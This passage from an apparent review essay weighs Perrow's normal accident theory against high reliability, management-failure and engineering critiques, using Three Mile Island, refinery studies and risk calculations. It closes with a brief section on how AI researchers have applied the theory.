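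Sagan favoured Perrow's theory, and added that people in such organisations have to act with limited time and information. Group interests, which Perrow later took up, also made training in the weapons system ineffective and often kept the organisation from learning, as he reports in *Accidents, Normal*. Some of the lessons it did learn made things worse.

Leveson and colleagues think the near misses prove less than Sagan supposed, because the same record could show either that the system was lucky or that it was well defended. At Volk Field, for example, the wiring fault fits Perrow's theory, but the officer on the runway did what high reliability theorists would hope for. The evidence about learning is less ambiguous. High reliability theory depends on organisations learning from their mistakes, and Sagan found many occasions when the one he studied had not.

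In later work, Sagan argued that redundancy may do more harm than good. Backups can fail together, as they did for Perrow's job candidate. Dulac and colleagues cite a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines after mechanics fitted three oil plugs without their sealing rings. Backups can also encourage people to take risks. The people who decided to launch *Challenger* on a cold morning in 1986 counted partly on a second ring to seal the rocket joint if the first failed, but the first ring's failure led to the second's.

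Extra parts also add dangers. As an invented example, suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, and that on any flight each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping and a 1 in a million chance of exploding and destroying the aircraft. With one engine, about 1,001 flights in a million end in disaster. With two, about 3 do, one because both engines stop and two because an engine explodes. A third engine leaves the total at about 3, because it removes almost all the remaining risk of every engine stopping but adds an equal risk of explosion. A fourth raises the total to about 4, because it adds the same explosion risk and there is almost no stopping risk left to remove.

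Leveson and colleagues conclude that redundancy works against random faults in loosely coupled systems, such as those the Berkeley group studied, but not against errors in the design itself.

### Management failure

In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner examined a series of disasters and found that the people responsible had ignored or missed warnings. He called such disasters failures of foresight. If he was right, managers who look for warnings and act on them can in principle prevent accidents, however complex the technology. Perrow strengthened this case by concluding that Bhopal, *Challenger*, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* were all avoidable.

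Hopkins's study of the 1998 explosion and fire at the Longford gas plant in Australia belongs to this tradition. According to *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), pipes from two neighbouring plants kept feeding the fire, and crews took a long time to isolate the burning plant because its many connections were poorly understood. Perrow could call this interactive complexity, but the pipes could have been traced before the fire, and a company can be expected to know its own pipework. Much of the disagreement is about whether such ignorance is a property of the plant or a fault of those who run it.

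Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, makes five objections, the first being that the theory covers only a small number of accidents. Perrow's own estimate that 5 or 10 per cent of accidents at nuclear plants were system accidents supports this objection. The sociologist John Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, accepts the point but does not consider it a defect. He argues that Perrow identified a restricted class of unavoidable accidents and that other theories can explain the rest. This is a good answer if some accidents belong to that class, but Hopkins came to doubt that any do. In a later article, *Issues in safety science*, he describes normal accident theory as one that "fails to explain any real accident". Three Mile Island is therefore a crucial case, and Hopkins re-examined it in 2001.

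The second objection is that Perrow defined his concepts too loosely to settle which accidents the theory covers. Downer replies that the normal accident is an ideal type, and that disputes over particular cases do not make the category useless. This reply may defend the category, but it does not defend the chart that is supposed to identify dangerous systems in advance. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admitted that he might have inferred complexity and coupling partly from how often each system had accidents. If he did, the chart can't be used to predict those accidents. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" without testing new systems and collecting better data. By 2001 he could cite a study of the petroleum industry that had tried to measure both properties.

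Leveson and colleagues add that the chart fits the accident record badly. Commercial aircraft, which Perrow rated as complex and tightly coupled, have very few accidents, while mining, which he rated as loosely coupled, has always been dangerous. This criticism is only partly valid, because the chart concerns system accidents and Perrow attributed most mining accidents to component failures. The critics also count chemical plants as manufacturing, although Perrow placed them among the complex, tightly coupled systems. Their objection to rating whole industries is stronger, since two plants that make the same product can have very different designs.

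Hopkins also thinks the theory is wrong in some crucial respects. The centralisation dilemma seems most open to challenge, because the aircraft carriers did switch between centralised and decentralised control. But that doesn't show that a nuclear plant could do the same during an unforeseen accident.

The fourth objection concerns the ideas about interest groups and power that Sagan and Perrow added in the 1990s. Hopkins argues that these replace the original theory instead of expanding it, since complexity and coupling may no longer be needed to explain accidents that managers cause by putting production ahead of safety. Perrow thought Sagan's additions gave a further reason for accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems, where uncertainty makes muddle and self-interest more damaging. But he kept the pure system accident separate. This preserves the original theory, but the additions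 then provide most of the explanation for actual disasters.

Finally, Hopkins finds the theory of very limited use for policy. Downer finds it useful for its unwelcome implication that no improvement will prevent every accident, so the only complete protection is not to build certain systems. After Three Mile Island, engineers could in theory have designed a nearly perfect relief valve for ten million dollars, but they could not have done the same for every other component. Perrow also proposed less drastic measures, such as making the owners of risky systems bear the full cost of their accidents.

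That proposal shows how much of the management argument Perrow came to accept. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property carefully. It cut its number of property inspectors and encouraged the rest to accept poor risks, because more premiums gave it more money to trade. Losses from fires and explosions rose, but the company's trading profits more than covered them, and the public bore the cost of the damage.

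Perrow's main reply to the management view is that it relies on hindsight. When investigators find two bad conditions at a plant after an accident, they blame those conditions. Nobody looks at the plants that had the same two conditions and no accident, so the investigators may overlook a third condition that made the difference. His example is a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that released toxic gas after the Bhopal disaster. Federal inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before the release. Afterwards they returned, found "an accident waiting [to] happen" and fined the company.

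This is a serious objection to any theory that relies on accident reports, including Perrow's, but it does not clear the managers. The first inspection may have been careless, which would make the West Virginia release another failure of foresight, this time by the regulator.

### Safety by design

Like Perrow, Leveson focuses on complexity and coupling, but *High reliability organizations* points out that she is more confident that engineers and managers can control them. She and her colleagues agree that both properties increase risk. They reject his claim that efforts to make such systems safer add complexity and so make accidents more likely. They think he reached this conclusion by considering redundancy and added safety devices as if engineers had few other ways to improve safety.

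Like Perrow, Dulac and colleagues use the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor, where a loose safety device blocked the coolant, as an example of protection that backfires. Perrow uses it to illustrate the limits of trying harder, while the engineers see it as a reason to try a different approach, because they regard backups and protective systems as among the least effective and most expensive ways of making a plant safe.

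They would rather remove the hazard. A factory can replace a toxic material with a harmless one, and a designer can leave out unnecessary connections or use plugs that fit only the right socket. An interlock can cut the power when someone opens the door to a high-voltage source. None of these measures requires a list of everything that might go wrong, and some make the system simpler. Engineers can also limit the harm from an accident. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

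The lifeboat is a strong reply to the argument that designers can never think of every combination of failures, but it works only if the designers have understood the emergency well enough. Downer describes an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage in flight in 1988, killing a flight attendant. The designers had divided the metal skin into panels ten inches square, separated by straps meant to stop a tear from spreading, whatever had started it. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. On this aircraft, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into a longer one, and the straps did not stop it.

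Official investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance. But Downer argues that the engineers had good reasons for their mistaken belief about how cracks grow, and that even perfectly careful people will sometimes hold such beliefs. In Perrow's terms, the accident was a component failure, which he thought preventable. If Downer is right, Perrow was too optimistic about preventing such failures.

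The engineers also criticise Perrow for assuming that accidents begin with something failing. Leveson and colleagues' main example is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Unfolding the spacecraft's legs during the descent produced a brief false signal, which is normal for such legs. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The legs, software and engines had all worked as specified, so backup copies would not have helped. Perrow could reply that he listed design among the things that can fail, but the loss still fits his definitions awkwardly because it involved one design oversight rather than a combination of separate failures.

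Leveson's alternative, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first state the conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then work out who or what enforces each condition, from the equipment up to managers and regulators, and what information each needs. Every controller, human or automatic, acts on some model of the system, and accidents often happen when that model no longer matches the system's actual state. For example, the lander's software registered a landing while the craft was still in the air, and the operators at Three Mile Island believed that an open valve was shut.

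Perrow's best defence is that he had recommended much of this himself. Dulac and colleagues go too far in saying that redundancy is the only engineering solution he considers. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow calls for some systems to be "completely redesigned to be more linear in their interactions and more loosely coupled", and he thought most systems that began in the dangerous cell had moved out of it. It is still disputed whether redesign is practical for the most dangerous technologies, and whether it would make them safe enough.

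Both sides see American nuclear plants as the result of choices. Perrow traces them to a small naval reactor that became less safe when the power industry enlarged it to save money. Leveson and colleagues say that the United States mandated one basic design. This overstates the uniformity, since the steam generators at Three Mile Island boiled dry far sooner than those of other makers. But that difference supports their larger point that the danger depends on the particular design, not just on the use of nuclear reactions.

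Cost is the main obstacle to redesign. Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that simple, loosely coupled systems are often less efficient, but the loss may be smaller than it appears. When they modelled NASA's plans for returning to the Moon, they found that rushing development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because hurried work had to be redone. Attending to safety from the start improved both the schedule and the budget, which surprised the managers.

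## Where the explanations disagree and what the evidence shows

### The warnings before Three Mile Island

Perrow and Hopkins disagree most sharply about Three Mile Island itself. Perrow wrote that nobody could have prevented the accident. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, Hopkins (2001) concluded that it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense and that management failures, especially in passing on information, readily explain it. He added that Perrow wanted to shift the blame away from the operators, and that the management explanation does this equally well. Several warnings that reached the reactor's manufacturer and the regulator in the 18 months before the accident support Hopkins's view.

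On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, which also had a Babcock and Wilcox reactor. Reactor pressure fell, the pressurizer water level rose, and the operators cut back the high-pressure injection. The record of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island shows that they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The plant was running at only 9 per cent power, and the core was not damaged. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, credits the recovery to Mike Derivan, who suddenly understood what was happening. The event supports both sides, because operators at another plant made the same mistake but corrected it about two hours sooner than the staff at Three Mile Island, though at low power they faced an easier emergency.

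Babcock and Wilcox sent an engineer named Kelley to investigate, and he wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with similar equipment not to cut the injection too soon. Perrow follows the memo through the company. Only one engineer replied, and he had misunderstood it. Kelley's superior, Dunn, kept pressing the issue, and by February 1978 a senior engineer had issued a serious warning that operators needed more precise instructions. The proposal then went to the customer service division, where a manager named Karrasch said he gave it to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. Meanwhile, the training department assured the engineers that operators already knew not to cut the injection, although the operators at Davis-Besse had just done so. Eventually a colleague met Karrasch at a water cooler and asked about the memo. Karrasch replied, roughly, that there was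 no problem, and hurried off to a meeting. The colleague could not tell whether he meant that the pressurizer would not fill up or that the core would stay covered, and did not pursue it.

Perrow says that Kelley first wrote his memo 19 months before the accident. This is slightly too long, since the Davis-Besse event came only 18 months before it. Otherwise his account agrees with the Commission's findings. The Commission also quotes a Babcock and Wilcox engineer who thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power.

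The NRC also had warnings. In January 1978 one of its officials pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake, but the NRC did not tell the utilities. It had also received an analysis of how the pressurizer level could rise while the reactor lost pressure. The analysis was by Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that was considering a Babcock and Wilcox reactor. Perrow writes that it reached the NRC in November 1977 and Babcock and Wilcox in April 1978. The company's engineers took nine months to reply that they had already considered these matters, and the accident happened two months later. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, describe Three Mile Island as an exact replica of earlier events in Ohio and at a Swiss plant. Perrow calls the earlier European accident only "somewhat similar".

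The Commission saw all this as a failure of communication. Perrow thinks that phrase explains very little and sides with Karrasch, who told the Commission that the memo had been a low priority because new NRC safety standards had given his office more urgent work. Perrow argues that everyone handled the warnings in the normal way and that the priority looks wrong only in retrospect. He also doubts that closer links between organisations would have helped. A single plant is tightly coupled, but the industry is a loose collection of plants, manufacturers, laboratories and regulators, which makes warnings easier to miss. If all of them passed on every problem at once, they would have too many warnings to deal with. Even operators who had received the new instruction would have needed to recognise the kind of accident it applied to.

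At 2,000 event reports a year, the NRC would have received about 3,000 between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. Unlike routine reports, Michelson's analysis and the Babcock and Wilcox memos described a particular mistake that could destroy a core, and one of them followed an event in which operators had made that mistake. Judging Perrow's defence would require a count of the equally specific warnings that arrived in the same period and were not followed by an accident, which neither Perrow nor the Commission supplies. Managers could hardly have acted on hundreds of such warnings, but they had little excuse if there were only a few. The nearest figure is for relief valves, which had stuck open nine times at Babcock and Wilcox plants before the accident without destroying a core, so a stuck valve alone was a poor predictor of core damage. Still, nine failures were few enough for the company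 to tell its customers about, and it had not done so.

The Commission also cites WASH-1400, a 1974 reactor safety study that the Atomic Energy Commission had ordered. WASH-1400 estimated that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which regulators concentrated, and that they could have the same consequences. The Commission concluded from these figures that the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the 400 or more reactor-years that American plants had already run. Yet the plant's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not say that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve, and adding this warning would not have made the reactor more complex.

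Hopkins therefore has the stronger argument about this accident. By March 1979 the manufacturer had seen the dangerous interaction, and the regulator had a written description of it. Perrow is right that experts disagreed about the correct instruction, and that the one issued afterwards caused trouble at another plant. These problems show that the instruction was hard to write, but operators would still have been better off knowing about Davis-Besse. The Davis-Besse event fits Perrow's definition more closely than Three Mile Island does, because it seems to have surprised both the operators and the manufacturer.

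### Measuring complexity and coupling

Even if Three Mile Island was preventable, complex and tightly coupled plants may have more accidents than others. To test this, researchers have to measure complexity and coupling before looking at the accident record. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that there had been very few tests of the theory since 1984 and presents one for this industry. Refineries are good subjects because many of them do similar work with different arrangements of equipment.

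Frederick Wolf, then at Pacific Lutheran University, devised an index of complexity for refineries. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, explains that Wolf treated a refinery as a network of processing units, the pipes between them, and the points where staff monitor or control flow, pressure and temperature. He used the number of each, along with knowledge of the refining process, to estimate the maximum number of states the whole plant could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials, and more fires and explosions.

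Perrow's theory predicts more releases at larger plants, but larger plants would also have more releases if they just had more parts that can fail. Suppose each processing unit has a 2 per cent chance of leaking in a year. A refinery with 10 units will average 0.2 leaks a year and one with 30 units will average 0.6, three times as many, even if no failure affects another. If the leaks came from unexpected interactions between pairs of units, the difference could be much larger, because 10 units form 45 pairs and 30 units form 435. The most useful evidence for Perrow would therefore be that releases rise faster than the number of units. Researchers would also have to separate system accidents from component failures, since Perrow expects component failures everywhere.

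In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), Wolf used the resources available to 70 American refineries between 1993 and 1997 to gauge how tightly coupled they were. He found a statistically significant relationship between resources and accidental releases (p = 0.01, meaning that a relationship this strong would appear by chance about one time in 100 if none existed). Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. This complicates the dispute with Hopkins, since managers who choose to run a refinery with few spare staff and supplies may make it tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. The same accident could then count as evidence for both theories.

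Sammarco tested an earlier step in Perrow's argument, the claim that complexity makes a system hard for people to understand. He worked on mine safety at an American government laboratory when computers were taking control of mining machinery that had once failed in familiar ways. In his experiment, 32 people operated a more complex and a less complex version of a computer-simulated lighting control system. Half began with each version so that practice would not favour either. After each set of tasks, they rated the system on questionnaires with five-point scales.

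Sammarco represented the system's requirements as a network of variables that depend on one another and calculated 15 measures of its structure. One was the number of independent paths through the network, which is one for a simple chain but can be many when there are branches and loops. Another counted how many variables depend directly on a single variable, which corresponds to Perrow's common-mode connections. Five of the measures correlated with the ratings of participants, who found the more complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use.

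The experiment supports Perrow's claim about understanding, but a lighting simulator cannot show whether confusion leads to serious accidents. The studies suggest that complexity can be measured within one kind of technology, but they do not support the bolder comparisons on Perrow's chart, which places nuclear plants, universities and dams on the same two scales. Wolf's index, for example, counts pipes and processing units, so it could not be applied to a university.

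### What inevitability predicts

Perrow's claim that system accidents are inevitable can be put as a calculation. If a plant has a chance *p* of an accident in any year, its chance of avoiding one that year is 1 − *p*. If the years are independent, the chance of avoiding an accident for *N* plant-years is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Chance of an accident per plant-year | After 400 plant-years | After 4,000 | After 40,000 |
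|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 98% | almost 100% |

If the chance of an accident stays constant and above zero, an accident is almost certain eventually, but it may take decades or many thousands of years. Calling an accident "inevitable" obscures this difference, which matters much more for policy than whether the chance is exactly zero.

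The calculation also depends on *p* staying constant, which high reliability theorists would dispute. Suppose a group of plants has a 10 per cent chance of an accident this year. If that chance never changes, the group has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through 50 years without an accident. But if the operators learn enough to cut the risk by a tenth every year, the group has about a 36 per cent chance of never having an accident, however long it runs. Perrow therefore needs to show both that learning cannot remove the risk and that it cannot reduce the risk quickly enough.

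Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, argue that no evidence could refute the theory. However long a system has run safely, a normal accident may still happen tomorrow. Analysts can also draw a system's boundaries so that a particular event does or does not count as a normal accident. They still want designers and operators to take the theory into account because, they say, even if it is a truism, society does not behave as if it were true.

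Their first objection applies to the claim that an accident is possible, but not to a numerical forecast. If someone put the risk at 1 in 1,000 per plant-year and plants then ran for 10,000 plant-years without an accident, that forecast would almost certainly be wrong, because such a run would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of happening if the risk were that high. Perrow made two forecasts that come close to being testable.

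In 1981 Perrow forecast about 16 more serious accidents or near accidents within five years, but he didn't define a near accident. He expected the industry to add 400 plant-years in that time, about as many as it had already run, so he was in effect assuming that the old rate would continue. He also thought that catastrophic accidents were rare enough to allow "another five or ten years of grace".

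Perrow made a clearer forecast in 1984, when he wrote that the probability of a meltdown was not one in a million a year but "more like one chance in the next decade". *Sudden Unexpected Death and the Mammalian Dive Response* (Vincenzi, 2019), a medical article, quotes the passage. Perrow's 1981 figures imply about 80 American plants, or 800 plant-years in a decade. If the one-in-a-million figure applied to each plant, the chance of a meltdown in that decade would have been less than 0.1 per cent. An average of one meltdown per decade implies a risk of about 1 in 800 per plant-year, and a 63 per cent chance of at least one meltdown in a decade.

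No American plant melted down in the following decade, but there was a 37 per cent chance of that even if Perrow's figure was right. The core at Three Mile Island had partly melted in 1979, and a meltdown so early in the industry's history makes a one-in-a-million risk very hard to believe. If Perrow meant the whole world, his forecast came true within two years, when Chernobyl exploded in 1986. He had forecast a meltdown of any kind, so Chernobyl supports his estimate of the danger, but it doesn't support his explanation, because he later denied that it was a system accident.

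The next major nuclear accident came in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the main and backup power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* contrasts this external cause with the internal events that began the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Perrow had written in his 1981 article that it was easy to imagine an earthquake or a storm knocking out a plant's main and backup power together. This was a good warning, but it makes Fukushima a poor example of an accident that nobody could anticipate. One external event disabled several defences at once, and engineers can look for such events in advance.

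*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compares engineers' predictions of nuclear risk with a database of 99 nuclear events that each caused losses of more than $50,000. Engineers usually make these predictions by listing the events that could start an accident, tracing the possible sequences and adding up their probabilities. The predictions significantly underestimated the losses. In the database, the chance of a loss larger than a given size fell roughly as that size raised to the power −0.7, so losses above $10 million were about a fifth as common as losses above $1 million. Because frequency falls more slowly than size grows, the few largest accidents dominate the total cost.

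This supports Perrow's suspicion of official risk estimates, since engineers cannot list combinations of failures they have not imagined. But their estimates would also be too low if the engineers assumed better maintenance or management than the plants had, so we cannot tell from the gap which explanation is correct.

Aviation provides stronger evidence against a constant risk. Perrow put aircraft in the same cell as nuclear plants, yet the rate of fatal accidents in commercial flying has fallen greatly since 1984. Perrow could answer, in line with *Accidents, Normal*, that aircraft have since moved out of that cell. But if analysts move a technology to a safer part of the chart because it has become safer, the chart can never be proved wrong. To test it, they would have to measure the change in complexity or coupling first and then see whether accidents declined.

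Perrow's decision to exclude Bhopal and Chernobyl creates a similar problem. It makes the theory harder to refute, though he was hardly trying to protect the theory, since the decision weakened his own case. A disaster that involved serious mismanagement does not count against the theory, and neither does a long period without system accidents, because Perrow expects them to be rare. If investigators nearly always find mismanagement after a disaster, few accidents will be left for the theory to explain.

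The organisational researcher Scott Snook studied a later candidate for a normal accident, in which two American fighter planes shot down two helicopters carrying United Nations peacekeeping officials. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and there had been no enemy action in the area for a year. The fighter pilots had challenged the helicopters by radio and flown past to look at them. Perrow emphasises that many small mistakes combined to cause this one failure in more than 1,000 flights, and that most of the hundreds of remedies adopted afterwards were irrelevant. But Snook also found substantial mismatches between the organisations involved, which a follower of Turner or Hopkins could call a management failure.

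A fairer test would give experienced inspectors the records of many similar plants, some of which later had serious accidents, without revealing which ones. If the inspectors could identify those plants from signs of bad management, this would support Hopkins. If they could not, but independent measures of complexity and coupling did predict the accidents, Perrow would have the better explanation.

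### Applications to artificial intelligence

AI researchers have mostly borrowed Perrow's theory without measuring its two conditions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites it alongside his later view that managers were at fault in several famous disasters. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) asserts that giving AI components a broader role makes systems harder to understand and so increases normal accidents.

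Recent work leans towards the management explanation. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that disasters come from inherently unforeseeable interactions and argue that people usually knew the risks but failed to act. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, attribute Three Mile Island to improvised workarounds that had become normal practice, and call this reading complementary to Perrow's. They see similar dangers in AI companies that face intense competition and evaluate their own products. They acknowledge that their historical cases show how such habits develop, but not how often they end in failure. *EAIR* (2026), on groups of AI agents in businesses, lists normal accidents among the older ideas that anticipated its risk categories.

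These papers give some reasons to think that AI systems are interactively complex, mainly that people struggle to understand them. They mostly assume that the systems are also tightly coupled. To establish that, researchers would need to measure how quickly failures spread and how much time people have to intervene.
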